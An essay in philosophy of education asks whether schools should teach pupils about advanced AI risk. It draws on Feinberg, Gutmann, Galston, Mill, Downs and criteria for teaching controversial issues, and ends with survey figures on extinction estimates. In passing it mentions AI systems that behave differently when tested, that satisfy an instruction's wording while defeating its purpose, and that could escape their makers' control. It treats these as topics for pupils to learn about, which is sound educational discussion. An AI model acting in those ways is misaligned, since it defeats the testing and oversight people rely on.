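Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, gave a more fundamental reason for thinking that children have claims on their education. His 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* begins by sorting rights by who holds them. Adults and children both have a right not to be assaulted. Only adults have rights that depend on being able to choose, such as the free exercise of religion. Children have some rights because they rely on others for food and shelter, and they also have what Feinberg called rights-in-trust. Millum's *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future* quotes his description of them as "rights that are to be saved for the child until he is an adult". For example, a two-month-old baby cannot walk down the pavement, but anyone who cut off its legs would already have violated its right to walk there later.

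Feinberg tested the idea on a court case. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen, but some parents from the Amish, a religious farming community, took theirs out after the eighth grade, at thirteen or fourteen. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the United States Supreme Court sided with the parents. The chief justice reasoned that two more years of compulsory schooling would let the state influence, and perhaps determine, the children's religious future. Murdoch (2014), in *Re-defining an Open Future*, explains that Feinberg rejected this reasoning, though he did not call the decision wrong. He thought the state should intervene only to give children the best chance of deciding their own future. Education, he wrote, should send the child into adult life with "as many open opportunities as possible".

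On Ebels-Duggan's reading in *Featured Philosop-her*, Feinberg thinks an option is open to someone only if it seems "live" to her, meaning that she can take it seriously as a possibility for her own life. This could apply to AI, since a school-leaver who has never heard that people work on controlling AI systems will not consider joining them, even though nothing prevents her.

Millum argues that the right is either too demanding or too vague to settle questions like this one. If children must have as many opportunities as possible, a school would also have to teach Mandarin, carpentry and the cello, since each creates opportunities. If they need only a reasonable range of skills and options, the right is plausible, but Feinberg gives no way to decide which ones to include. In a separate article, *No right to an open future*, Millum argues that the sound claims people make in the name of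 this right rest on the child's interests, or on other rights that nobody disputes.

He seems to be right about this, which helps schools. One can ask how much a child loses by not learning about AI and how hard that loss is to repair, instead of whether AI belongs to an open future. Millum notes that some skills are very difficult to acquire after childhood, but a twenty-year-old who left school knowing nothing about AI can still learn the basics. She may never do so, though, because school is the last place where the state reaches nearly everyone.

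Losing control of advanced AI would close every child's future at once. If Evan Hubinger is right to put the danger above 10% within a decade, then the duty to keep children's futures open falls mainly on the companies that build the systems and the governments that could restrain them, and a lesson would help only indirectly.

### From offering a lesson to requiring attendance

If the claim to be taught belongs to the pupil, it is odd to enforce it against her wishes, since a person who is owed money can forgive the debt. Whether a pupil can likewise release the school from its duty depends partly on what a right is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* describes two competing theories. On the will theory, having a right means having the power to enforce or waive someone else's duty, so a pupil with a right to AI lessons could decline them. On the interest theory,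 a right protects something important to its holder's welfare, so she may have it even if she would rather go without the lessons. Only the interest theory can explain a right to education that a six-year-old cannot give up.

Feinberg accepted that protecting a child's future autonomy "often requires preventing his free choice now". Children's poor judgment is the usual explanation, but it cannot be the whole reason. According to *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, John Stuart Mill allowed people to override children for their own good because children's capacities are limited, yet he rejected the same treatment of adults who are "equally incapable of self-government". Similarly, Dabbagh et al. believe that adults need AI education for many of the same reasons as children, but would make it compulsory for adults only in special cases, if at all. The importance of the knowledge therefore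 cannot explain why a child should have to attend.

The explanation is partly that the compulsion ends with childhood, and partly that a required lesson adds little to the burden of a school day that is already compulsory. Both make compulsion less of a burden, but neither is a reason to impose it.

A school has such a reason when the pupil cannot yet see what she would lose by refusing, and when the loss would be serious or hard to repair. Vaccination is a familiar parallel, since the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights holds that states may have to protect children whose parents refuse it on grounds that scientists consider false. Teaching an eight-year-old not to send photographs and secrets to a chatbot is a milder case of the same kind, because she cannot foresee the consequences and may not be able to get the photographs back. There is no comparable scientific agreement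 on forecasts of human extinction, and a lesson at fifteen could repair any harm a child suffers by not hearing them at eight.

The justification also weakens as children get older. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child asks states to respect children's "evolving capacities", meaning their growing competence, understanding and independence. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) treats *Yoder* as a case about a fifteen-year-old who had no say in her own education. Justice William Douglas objected at the time that the Court weighed the parents' wishes against the state's without finding out what all the children wanted. A sixteen-year-old who would rather spend the hour on music is not obviously making a mistake, and she can learn about AI later if she changes her mind.

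A child may be unable to judge a subject she has never encountered. This is a good argument for a short compulsory introduction, after which pupils may drop the subject. It would justify something like the two-hour module in Winnipeg, or a few lessons within citizenship classes, but not a weekly class through secondary school. The same reasoning would justify a short introduction to law or economics, so it cannot show that AI should take priority over them.

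Official language can obscure the difference between offering AI teaching and requiring it. WAM (2026), the UAE's state news agency, reported in September 2026 that Abu Dhabi was introducing a "model of AI entitlement" in more than 170 private schools, from kindergarten to Grade 12. Schools may teach AI as a separate subject or within others, but pupils in Grades 4 to 12 take a standardised AI test twice a year and get extra lessons if it reveals gaps. For pupils who have to take the test, the AI content is much closer to compulsory than to an entitlement.

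### Protection from risks that a pupil cannot avoid

Sex and drug education is meant to protect pupils by changing what they do. A pupil learns that a drug is dangerous, refuses it, and avoids the harm. Pupils can avoid several AI harms in the same way. A fourteen-year-old who gets a call in her mother's voice asking for money can hang up and ring her mother back, if someone has told her that software can copy voices. A pupil who notices that he can no longer start an essay without a chatbot can practise writing without one. Deepfake pictures are a harder case, because a girl who knows that her classmates could fake a picture of her still cannot stop them. But she can learn whom to tell, and her classmates can learn how the picture would harm her.

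A pupil cannot refuse a loss-of-control accident as she can refuse a drug. Nobody at Hugging Face could have avoided the July attack by declining to use a chatbot, and if a far more capable system one day escaped its makers' control, people who had studied the danger at school would suffer along with everyone else. The same is true of a biological weapon made with AI's help. Concentration of power is an intermediate case, because a pupil can decide which companies to trust with her data, but one person's decision changes very little. The comparison with drug education is therefore a good argument for lessons on scams, deepfakes and dependence, but a poor one for lessons on large-scale risk.

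Genetic testing is a closer parallel because it can reveal a danger that the individual cannot avoid. Doctors generally advise against testing healthy children for untreatable diseases that begin in adulthood, such as Huntington's disease, so that the children can decide as adults whether they want to know. Millum lists such testing among the questions on which writers invoke the right to an open future. On that view, the right can protect a child from unwanted knowledge as well as from ignorance. The parallel is imperfect because a genetic result is private, while warnings about AI are in the news. A society can also act on those warnings even if a single child cannot. The parallel is still a reason to leave extinction out of primary lessons.

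Advocates can reply that knowledge has uses besides avoiding harm, such as choosing a career. Jacob Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic, so a pupil who is 15 now could be doing similar work, or regulating the companies that do it, within about twelve years. She can aim for such work only if she knows it exists. But few pupils will take it up, and an optional course or a visiting speaker would reach most of those who might. Far more pupils will wonder which ordinary jobs AI will change, and they can study that question without hearing about loss of control.

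Pupils can also use what they learn for activism. The Committee on the Rights of the Child wants children to have the training and support to be "effective advocates for their rights", and pupils too young to vote can still write to a representative or join a campaign. This argument is more democratic than protective, because it treats pupils as members of the public with a part in a shared decision rather than as potential victims. Schools may teach pupils how to campaign, but should take care not to recruit them to a cause.

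The most immediate reply is that pupils are already frightened. They have seen the headlines, and a teacher could put the warnings in proportion by telling them that Coxon himself said present models carry no risk of extinction, and that Dario Amodei conceded the July breach hurt nobody. That would help a pupil who is losing sleep. But a compulsory lesson would also reach pupils who had not been worried, and some of them might start to worry. A well-informed teacher can answer a frightened pupil without raising the subject with the whole year group. The argument from fear is therefore a stronger case for training teachers to respond than for compulsory content.

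### Lessons that go out of date

Even a pupil with a strong claim to learn about AI has no claim to learn things that will soon be false. AI products change faster than curricula. The article by Dabbagh et al., published in April 2024, listed Bard among the language models already affecting education, but Google had renamed it two months earlier. An outdated product name does little damage, but outdated advice can do more. People used to spot fake pictures by counting the fingers, because early image generators drew hands badly. A pupil who still relies on that test will trust a fake with the right number of fingers.

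The usual answer is to teach principles that outlast the products. The Royal Society's speakers wanted every pupil to understand algorithms, probability and data processing, and to judge whether a source is credible. An MIT Media Lab curriculum for middle-school pupils, described by Dabbagh et al., teaches them to think of algorithms as opinions and has them redesign YouTube's recommendation system with ethics in mind. The lesson would still apply if YouTube closed. Comparable principles exist for advanced AI. A system can follow the wording of an instruction while defeating its purpose, and one that behaves well in a test may not behave well outside it. People who sell a product are not neutral sources of information about it, and a small chance of an enormous harm may deserve more attention than a large chance of a minor one.

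But the more durable a principle is, the less it has to do with AI. Probability belongs in mathematics, and judging sources in history and English. If AI lessons taught only such principles, schools would do better to teach those subjects well and drop the new requirement.

AI lessons can add practice in applying the principles to a case that pupils would otherwise meet only in headlines. A pupil who can work out the odds of throwing two sixes may still have no idea what to make of a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, a number based on judgement rather than a count of past catastrophes. Someone has to replace examples like this regularly. Dabbagh et al. call for continual revision and scientific evaluation, but the Royal Society's speakers described persistent shortages of specialist computing teachers in Britain, and these teachers are the people most likely to notice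 when a lesson has become wrong.

AI risk is also difficult to teach because the dispute about it may change, as well as the technology. By the time English pupils start the new curriculum in September 2028, the evidence on loss of control could look considerably stronger or weaker than it did in 2026. A legally binding curriculum could sensibly set the questions pupils should be able to discuss, such as how people can check a system more capable than they are. Incidents, forecasts and company names would go in guidance that the government can revise every year.

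## Informed participation in decisions about AI

Learning about loss-of-control accidents cannot protect a pupil from one, so a pupil's own interest is only a weak reason for lessons on large-scale AI risk. Citizens can do more together because they elect the governments that could inspect AI companies, slow them down or leave them alone. The democratic argument for AI-risk education is that voters should be able to tell these policies apart and judge them.

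### Four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Decisions about how companies build, test and release advanced AI affect everyone, including people who never use it.
2. In a democracy, such decisions are legitimate only if citizens are able to judge them.
3. Most citizens will not gain that ability unless somebody teaches them.
4. School is the one place where the state reaches nearly all future voters.

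If all four are true, a government has good reason to make schools teach what citizens need to judge these decisions, and to make every pupil attend.

People on opposite sides of the dispute about AI risk can agree that decisions about AI affect everyone. If Evan Hubinger is right about the danger, a careless release could kill anyone. If Yann LeCun is right that fears of a takeover are overblown, needless restrictions would hold back inventions that everyone could use. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar point about existing systems, which influence who gets a loan or a university place and what political content people see. They propose a "right to AI", under which the people affected would help to set the aims of AI systems and the limits of acceptable risk. They also use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 scale of citizen participation, whose lowest levels are exercises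 that educate participants but give them no influence. A school course on AI would belong at that end of the scale if companies still made all the decisions.

The premise about legitimacy is too strong. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, yet most accept its decisions, because an elected government appoints the bank's governors and can change their instructions. A more plausible version is that enough citizens must follow the dispute about AI to make governments answer for what they allow. But if a tenth of the population would be enough, an optional course could supply them, though people who skipped it would still vote. The best reason to teach everyone is that volunteers would come mostly from educated homes, and their interests may differ from those of a call-centre worker whose job AI could replace.

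News coverage in 2026 told people that researchers were worried about AI, but it was less useful for learning which public bodies can act on those worries. Ordinary AI literacy courses may not fill the gap. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, examined four frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. All four concentrate on operating AI tools, checking their output and using them responsibly, and none covers participation in governance in any depth. Lund and Teel attribute this to the interests of the institutions that write the curricula, which they say are typically the ones that create AI systems. Their own examples are poor evidence for this, since neither the Department of Labor nor UNESCO sells AI systems. A simpler explanation is that most governments want AI lessons for the sake of jobs.

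Besides their reach, schools have the advantage of teaching people while they are young. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civic Education* cites research that found civic habits and values are easier to change at that age. Unfortunately, this is just as useful to a government that wants to pass on its own opinions.

### How much a democracy must teach

In *Democratic Education* (1987), the American political philosopher Amy Gutmann gave an influential account of the minimum education citizens need to take part in democracy. She restated its central ideas in a 1993 article, *Democracy & Democratic Education*. She argues that education should prepare citizens for "conscious social reproduction", meaning that they decide together which parts of their society to keep and which to change. They can do so only if schools have taught them to reason about politics.

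*Supplement for Sixth Class* (Hauptli, 2026), a set of notes for students of the book, quotes the principle that sets Gutmann's minimum. Some children may get a better education than others only if the difference does not "deprive any child of the ability to participate effectively in the democratic process". Elected authorities may choose between spending more on schools and spending on something else only once this threshold is met. Gutmann put the threshold well above what a person needs to hold a job. She noted that nine out of ten American seventeen-year-olds could read and describe a job advertisement, but fewer than six in ten could understand a short passage about the role of the Supreme Court.

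Gutmann did not write about AI, but she accepted that what counts as an adequate education may change over time. If the control of advanced AI becomes a main issue at elections, some knowledge of it could become part of the minimum. The same would be true of pensions, migration and energy, and a school that taught every election issue would have little time for anything else. Gutmann's own solution is to have pupils practise argument. In the 1993 article she praises a lesson that Diane Ravitch, a historian of education, watched at a high school in Brooklyn. The teacher asked whether the United States had been right to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and kept asking pupils for their reasons until most had tried out several positions. They also covered much of the politics of the war. A class could argue in the same way about whether OpenAI should have needed permission to resume tests after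 the Hugging Face breach, with perhaps an hour of preparation about AI.

Gutmann also sets two limits on what a government may do with schools, even when a majority of voters would like to go further. *Supplement For Third Class* (Hauptli, 2023) quotes her saying that they "limit democratic authority in the name of democracy itself". Nonrepression forbids the state, or any group within it, to use education to restrict rational discussion of different ways of life and kinds of society. A syllabus that left out the case against regulating AI would breach it, and so would a ministry's order that teachers avoid discussing loss of control of AI because the country is in a race to develop it. Nondiscrimination forbids denying any educable child an education adequate for democratic politics, whatever the child's race or sex and however little the parents care. Under this principle, a government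 could not leave essential political teaching to schools that happen to have a knowledgeable parent volunteer.

William Galston, an American political theorist, asks for less. Harry Brighouse, a philosopher of education, sets out Galston's argument in *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy* (1998). People who benefit from a liberal state owe a fair share of the effort of keeping it stable, so the state may teach the virtues that its stability depends on, but it may not require lessons that train pupils to question their own way of life. Galston wants all citizens to live peacefully beside people who live differently and to meet the "minimal conditions of reasonable public judgment". They should be able to assess the character of candidates and the record of officeholders. He explained in the summary of *Civic education* (1991), a chapter of his book *Liberal Purposes*, that he wanted an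 approach more hospitable to moral and religious traditionalists than liberal theory usually is.

By Galston's standard, voters need to be able to judge the politicians who regulate AI, but they don't need to understand the technology. A voter who checks whether a minister kept her promise to appoint inspectors meets this standard. Teaching this would take almost no extra lesson time, since a good citizenship course already covers it. But that voter will have trouble telling whether the inspections are useful if she has never heard that an AI system may behave differently when people are testing it.

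Galston's teaching method is harder to accept. He doubted that many people come to embrace liberal principles through rational enquiry, so he recommended teaching that is "far more rhetorical than rational", with a moralising history full of national heroes. He meant this to build loyalty to a country's basic institutions, and nothing in the passage suggests he would use it to teach a policy dispute. A ministry that taught AI policy this way would celebrate the nation's AI pioneers instead of explaining what people disagree about.

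Eamonn Callan, another philosopher of education, wants civic education to go further than Galston does. In *Creating Citizens* (1997), he argues that a liberal democracy has to pass on commitment to its institutions even when this conflicts with some citizens' convictions, but becomes repressive unless it gives parents wide freedom to pass on their own beliefs. His answer to this dilemma is that schooling should at some stage bring children to engage, sympathetically and critically, with ways of life at odds with their family's. He had already criticised Galston's heroic history in a 1994 article, arguing that schools can interest pupils in public life without falsifying the past.

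Under Callan's approach, an AI lesson would have to do more than summarise each side fairly. A boy whose mother works for an AI company would have to make the best case for halting her work, and a girl whose family campaigns against data centres would have to defend building them. This is good training for political life, but it takes more time and a more skilful teacher, and parents are most likely to object to this kind of lesson.

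Gutmann's threshold is the most useful of these standards for deciding what to require, because it sets a minimum and leaves the rest to elected authorities. Brighouse objects that her idea of citizenship demands too much, and some people do keep the law, pay their taxes and want nothing to do with politics. A short course that taught pupils to follow a public argument about AI would demand little even of such people.

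### Consent to a risk that somebody else imposes

Some advocates compare the public to a patient. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult without her informed consent, but AI companies, on this view, are imposing a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. If votes are to count as agreement, voters should know roughly as much about the risks of AI as a patient would about the risks of surgery.

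| What a patient should hear | What a citizen would need to know |
|---|---|
| What the doctor proposes to do | Companies are trying to build systems more capable than today's, perhaps more capable than any person |
| The serious risks | The harms that could follow, and how far experts disagree about their likelihood |
| The likely benefits | What the systems might contribute, for example to medicine and science |
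| The alternatives, including no treatment | Slower development, outside inspection, a halt, or no new rules |
| Any interest the doctor has in the choice | Who makes money or gains power from each option |

Citizens can take part in decisions about AI without knowing how a computer multiplies the numbers inside a model, just as patients can consent to an anaesthetic without understanding its chemistry. A few lessons would cover what citizens do need to know.

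Under English and Scottish law, doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. The UK Supreme Court set this test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and there was a 9 to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would stick during birth. Her doctor did not mention it, partly because she thought that women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did stick, and the child was left with severe disabilities. By the same reasoning, a government must not withhold information about AI risks for fear that voters would demand a halt. The parallel is weaker on probabilities, because doctors can estimate them from past births and there is no comparable record of losses of control over AI.

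A more basic difference is that a patient decides only for herself, while a majority decides for everyone. Montgomery could have refused a vaginal birth even if every other woman in the hospital had accepted one. If 51% of voters choose a party that promises to let AI companies proceed, the other 49% face the same risk, as do children and people in other countries, who had no vote. A well-informed majority can make that decision democratic, but it cannot consent on behalf of the people it outvoted. A patient can also usually stop a course of treatment, whereas voters may be unable to reverse the release of a dangerous system. And because parties in a general election have policies on hundreds of subjects, a vote for the winner may not show what the voter thinks about AI.

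Brighouse describes a more modest standard that many liberal theorists share. A state is legitimate if reasonable and informed citizens would consent to it, a good majority actually do consent, and they do so freely, without the state manipulating them. Teaching about AI could help with the last two conditions.

The medical comparison also gives no reason to make anyone attend a lesson. Doctors have a duty to inform patients, but patients may decline to hear the details. Applied to AI, this duty requires companies and governments to publish what they know, and perhaps requires schools to offer a course. John Stuart Mill instead compared voters to jurors, who should not decide by personal preference because the verdict falls on someone else. Jurors must also hear the evidence, even if it bores them. Pupils who decline to learn about public questions will later help decide them for others.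 This gives a reason for compulsory lessons that the child's own interest could not. But it justifies only a modest requirement, because a voter would have to prepare for hundreds of questions, whereas a juror hears one case.

### Voters with little reason to learn

The economist Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why a sensible person might learn almost nothing about politics, which economists call rational ignorance. Suppose the better of two AI policies would be worth £5,000 more to a voter than the other, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. Her expected gain from voting for the better side is half a penny, which is too little to justify reading a single article.

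Ilya Somin, an American law professor, took the argument further in *Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2013). He pointed out that Americans' political knowledge had hardly risen over several decades, even though they were spending more years in education, and he doubted that governments want to produce better-informed voters. His remedy is to make government smaller and more local, so that people can move to places whose policies they like and therefore have a strong reason to learn about those policies. This may work for schools or property taxes, but it would not work for an AI system that escapes its makers' control, because people could not escape it by moving.

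Downs's arithmetic changes if the voter cares at all about other people. In a country of 60 million, a policy worth £5,000 to each person is worth £300 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance of securing it is worth £300,000. Even if she gives each stranger a thousandth of the weight she gives herself, that chance is worth £300 to her, enough to justify an evening's reading if the reading makes her much more likely to choose well. Many people vote even though they would stay at home on a purely selfish calculation.

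Rational ignorance also supports making the lessons compulsory. If everyone would be better off with informed voters but nobody gains much by becoming one, too few people will choose to become informed, just as voluntary taxes would raise too little money. Pupils are in school anyway, so the lesson takes no extra time out of their day. Somin's point about schooling remains a serious difficulty. An adult who learned about AI at fifteen has no more reason than anyone else to keep up with it at thirty-five, and requiring the lesson achieved nothing if she remembers none of it. The lesson should therefore teach things she might still use after forgetting the details, such as which public body inspects AI companies and how to find its reports.

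### Leaving the decisions to experts

Most people have to let specialists judge AI most of the time, just as passengers rely on others to inspect the aeroplane, but it is difficult to choose which specialists to trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 2001 that a layperson faced with rival experts could compare how well they argue, how many other experts agree with them, what qualifications they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

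These tests do not give a clear result for AI. Jacob Coxon and Yann LeCun both have inside knowledge of the technology, but they disagree about the danger. Many of the best-informed people work for companies that would gain or lose from regulation. Coxon seems to have no such interest, but people without one can still be mistaken. Nobody has a record of correct forecasts about superintelligence, because it does not exist yet.

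A citizen who wants to defer to experts on AI needs to know quite a lot about them. Pupils could practise this in class by taking a statement about AI and finding out who made it, who employs that person and which specialists disagree. Done badly, the exercise would teach them that everyone says what they are paid to say, so a teacher would have to add that someone with a stake in the matter may still be telling the truth.

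Experts also cannot settle how much risk is worth taking. If every researcher agreed that a new system had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a good chance of curing several cancers, people would still disagree about whether to release it, and the researchers' expertise would not make their preferences count for more. Gutmann makes a similar argument about schools in a passage reproduced by Hauptli (2026), in *Gutmann On How Our Democratic Society Should Make Decisions About Education*. She rejects Kant's advice to leave schools to "the most enlightened experts". She admits that public debate will sometimes produce the wrong policy, but thinks its policies will be better informed by the values of the people who must live with them.

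### Pupils who will vote too late

England's new curriculum starts in September 2028. A pupil who turns 15 during that school year will be too young to vote in the general election due by August 2029, even if Parliament has lowered the voting age to 16 by then. She may have to wait until 2034 for the next one. If the worst fears that Coxon reported come true as soon as predicted, she will never get to use what she learned in a general election, though within Hubinger's ten years she might vote in one.

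Faster AI development is a problem for advocates of these lessons, because it strengthens the case for public decisions about AI while reducing what a lesson for fifteen-year-olds can contribute to them. If dangerous systems are five years away, the people who need the lesson are already adults. If they are thirty years away, today's pupils will make up much of the electorate, but some of what they learned will be out of date.

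Pupils can have some influence before they are old enough to vote. In an American experiment published in 2019, Danielle Lawson and colleagues found that parents became more concerned about climate change after their children studied it at school. Conversations at home might spread knowledge about AI in the same way. But a ministry that wants to reach parents would do better to address them directly than through their children.

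Governments will probably have to decide about AI many times. They began to regulate nuclear power in the 1940s and still argue about it. Unless the first decisions about AI turn out to be irreversible, later ones will cover inspection, liability, military use and agreements with other countries, and today's pupils will help elect the governments that make them. The democratic argument for teaching about AI is therefore strongest if AI develops at a moderate pace or if controlling it remains a long political task. Since nobody knows whether either is true, it would be unwise to present school lessons as an emergency measure.

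### Enabling judgement or recruiting support

Some people who fear advanced AI may want schools to teach about it because they expect pupils to grow up favouring strict regulation. They might be right about the effect, but it would be a bad reason for a government to require the lessons.

Brighouse explains why, although he is writing about loyalty to the state and not about AI. A government's authority depends on citizens freely accepting it, and their acceptance proves little if the government used their schooling to produce it. He compares such schooling to putting a "loyalty drug" in the water supply. Likewise, a minister who had taught a generation to want strict AI laws could not then cite its wishes as an independent reason for passing them. The same is true of a minister who taught pupils pride in the nation's AI industry and then cited public support for leaving it alone. The political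 theorist Sheldon Wolin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civic Education*, saw this danger in civic education generally, which may teach an identity that reflects "the needs of power".

Recruitment also damages schools. In *Against Civic Schooling*, Murphy (2013) considers the teaching materials produced after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American teachers asked for help with a frightening event, as some did with the AI news in 2026. The National Education Association, a teachers' union, offered historical background, moral lessons and advice on comforting pupils. Murphy argues that imposing partisan ideas of civic virtue on pupils breaks the trust that public schools depend on. Parents who believe that teachers are campaigning may stop trusting them on other subjects too.

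Schools rightly teach pupils to support some causes. Gutmann observes that children learn that bigotry is bad by first coming to find it repellent and later understanding the reasons, not by hearing it presented as one option among many. She wants schools to cultivate toleration, truthfulness and nonviolence in this way, because people who lack these virtues cannot settle disagreements by discussion. A law requiring companies to get a licence before training a large AI model is different, because it is one of the things citizens are supposed to discuss.

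An advocate might argue that a real danger of extinction justifies putting some pressure on pupils' opinions. But if the danger were well established, teachers could explain the evidence, as they do with antibiotic resistance. Pressing pupils towards one policy if the danger is uncertain would hide that uncertainty from the people who will have to act on it.

The most practical way to tell whether advocates want to improve pupils' judgement or recruit them to support regulation is to ask whether they would still support the lesson if it left pupils less inclined to regulate AI. A school can check whether pupils are able to state the best case against their own view and name evidence that would change their minds, but it should not judge the lesson by how many favour regulation. Lawson and colleagues measured parents' concern about climate change, which is reasonable for researchers to study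 but would be the wrong target for a compulsory AI course.

Even a scrupulous lesson will influence pupils' opinions somewhat, because a ministry that chooses a subject tells them that it matters. Brighouse accepts that civic education influences pupils, but allows it only if they also learn to examine critically the values it teaches. In lessons about AI, those values include the belief that the public should have a say at all. Pupils should therefore hear the case for leaving decisions to specialists or the market, and be free to agree with it.

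## Which claims about advanced AI may be taught as settled

A lesson that aims to improve pupils' judgement about AI still has to teach some things as fact, or pupils will have nothing to reason from. Many claims about advanced AI fall between documented events, such as the Hugging Face breach, and forecasts that nobody can yet check. Philosophers of education have argued since the 1980s about how to sort such claims.

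How teachers teach a claim depends on whether they treat it as settled or controversial. In directive teaching, the teacher aims to get pupils to accept a particular answer, as when a science teacher explains why the Earth goes round the Sun. In non-directive teaching, the teacher sets out several answers with the reasons for each and endorses none. A controversial issue is a question that schools should teach non-directively, and there are rival tests for identifying such questions.

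### Three tests for an open question

The simplest test of whether a claim is settled is whether people disagree about it, which philosophers call the behavioural criterion. A teacher can apply it by reading the news. But some people deny that the Holocaust happened, and that is no reason for any school to treat it as an open question. Anyone who uses this test has to say how many people must disagree and whether their reasons must be good. If the reasons must be good, the test no longer depends only on whether people disagree.

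Robert Dearden, a British philosopher, proposed that different test in 1981. Under this epistemic criterion, a matter is controversial when people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. Michael Hand, another British philosopher, made the best-known case for it in a 2008 article, *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* Hand thinks schools exist largely to help pupils form beliefs for good reasons. A teacher who stays neutral when the evidence for an answer is decisive conceals how strong it is, while one who endorses an answer without decisive evidence claims to know more than anyone does. Hand applied the test to homosexuality and argued that the moral objections to it fail, so schools should not present its morality as an open question, however many people still objected.

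In *The Political Classroom* (2015), the American education scholars Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy propose a political criterion, under which a policy question is open if it is being contested in public life, for instance on ballots, in courts and legislatures, or in the demands of political movements. The test suits a subject that prepares pupils for arguments they will meet as voters, but it depends on what politicians choose to argue about. Twenty years ago almost no politician was discussing whether to slow AI down, yet the question was not settled. Hess and McAvoy do not intend the test for facts, and if a teacher used it that way, a party could make any fact count as open by denying it.

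The criteria give different results for conspiracy theories, because many people believe them and some politicians repeat them. Bezalel, in *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, concluded from case studies that the behavioural and political criteria both fail for these theories. He found the epistemic criterion necessary but not sufficient, and wanted teachers to cultivate intellectual virtues as well. For AI, this would mean showing pupils how to change their minds without embarrassment, as well as telling them which claims have turned out to be wrong.

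### Objections to the epistemic criterion

Hand's test is difficult to apply when the arguments are technical. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the work behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio think AI could end in catastrophe, while LeCun thinks such fears are overblown. A citizenship teacher cannot work out alone who is wrong. The test does not require her to, because disagreement among people who know the evidence this well is a strong sign that the evidence does not yet settle the matter, though it is not proof, since experts can also be stubborn.

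Warnick and Smith, two American philosophers of education, accused the test's supporters of overlooking how many dimensions the problem has. They recommended soft-directive teaching, in which a teacher may share her view and her reasons while encouraging pupils to disagree. A teacher could then say that she finds the fear of extinction unconvincing and help the class argue against her. This seems better suited to a debating club than to a compulsory lesson, where the same teacher may be marking pupils' work. Part of the objection also does not apply to Hand's position. He defines directive teaching by whether the teacher endorses an answer, so a directive teacher can still run a discussion in which pupils challenge hers.

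John Tillson's *When to Teach for Belief* (2017) defends the test only for "momentous propositions", roughly those where it matters a great deal that people believe the truth, but rejects two of Hand's main arguments for it. On this version, a teacher must decide whether claims about the chance of a catastrophe are settled, but not whether every statement in an AI company's press release is.

Tillson has also defended the test against public reason liberals, who think the state should act only on grounds that all politically reasonable citizens could accept. They would keep the test, but only within limits that such citizens accept. *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (Tillson, 2023) replies that this restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself. The dispute would matter for AI if many otherwise reasonable people came to deny that a well-documented incident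 happened, because Tillson's approach would let schools go on teaching it as fact.

Critics have also doubted that one test can cover both facts and values. Hand (2026), in *Revisited*, reviewed the objections to his 2008 article and concentrated on one he calls the "value worry", which he thinks fails. In *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), he argued that some moral rules, such as those against killing and stealing, are so well justified that schools should teach them as settled. People need these rules to live together at all. Other moral questions remain open because the arguments on each side are reasonable but not decisive.

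Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, thinks the debate over criteria rests on false assumptions, and takes a more pragmatic view. An experienced teacher may well do better by judging her own class than by following a formula. But a ministry writing for thousands of schools cannot rely on each teacher's judgment, and needs a rule that parents and teachers can check. The epistemic criterion is the best available rule for factual claims about AI. The political criterion is a useful second check for policy, since questions under debate in parliament deserve particular care.

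### Mill's rule for examinations

In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill proposed a way to examine children on disputed subjects without requiring the examiner to settle the dispute. The state would test every child each year from an early age and fine a father whose child failed without good excuse. Because this would give the state power over opinion, Mill wanted examinations above the basic skills to cover only facts and established science. He thought that on religion, politics and other disputed subjects, examiners should ask only about "the matter of fact that such and such an opinion is held", by whom and on what grounds. An atheist could take an examination on the arguments for Christianity, as long as he did not have to say he believed them.

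Under Mill's rule, an examiner could not ask pupils whether AI will probably cause human extinction and mark one answer wrong. She could ask them to name someone who thinks the chance is above 10% and explain that person's reasons, then do the same for someone who thinks the danger is overblown. Pupils' own opinions of the subject would not affect their marks.

Mill's rule includes no test for deciding which subjects are disputed, so an examiner still needs one of the criteria above. The examiner also chooses which opinions to include, and could pair a strong advocate for one side with a crank for the other. And pupils can memorise who said what without understanding it. Asking for the grounds of each opinion as well as the names reduces that problem, as does following Mill's advice in chapter 2 that people should hear an opinion from those who hold it. Pupils should read LeCun's own words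 as well as a summary by someone who fears AI, and Hinton's as well as a summary by a sceptic.

### What AI researchers think of the danger

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. It sent the latest round in December 2024 to 19,874 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and the results appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, 2,052 people (10%) replied. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

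The researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is the 2023 wording, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and the group keeps its questions almost unchanged between rounds. The median (middle) answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some people gave very large numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

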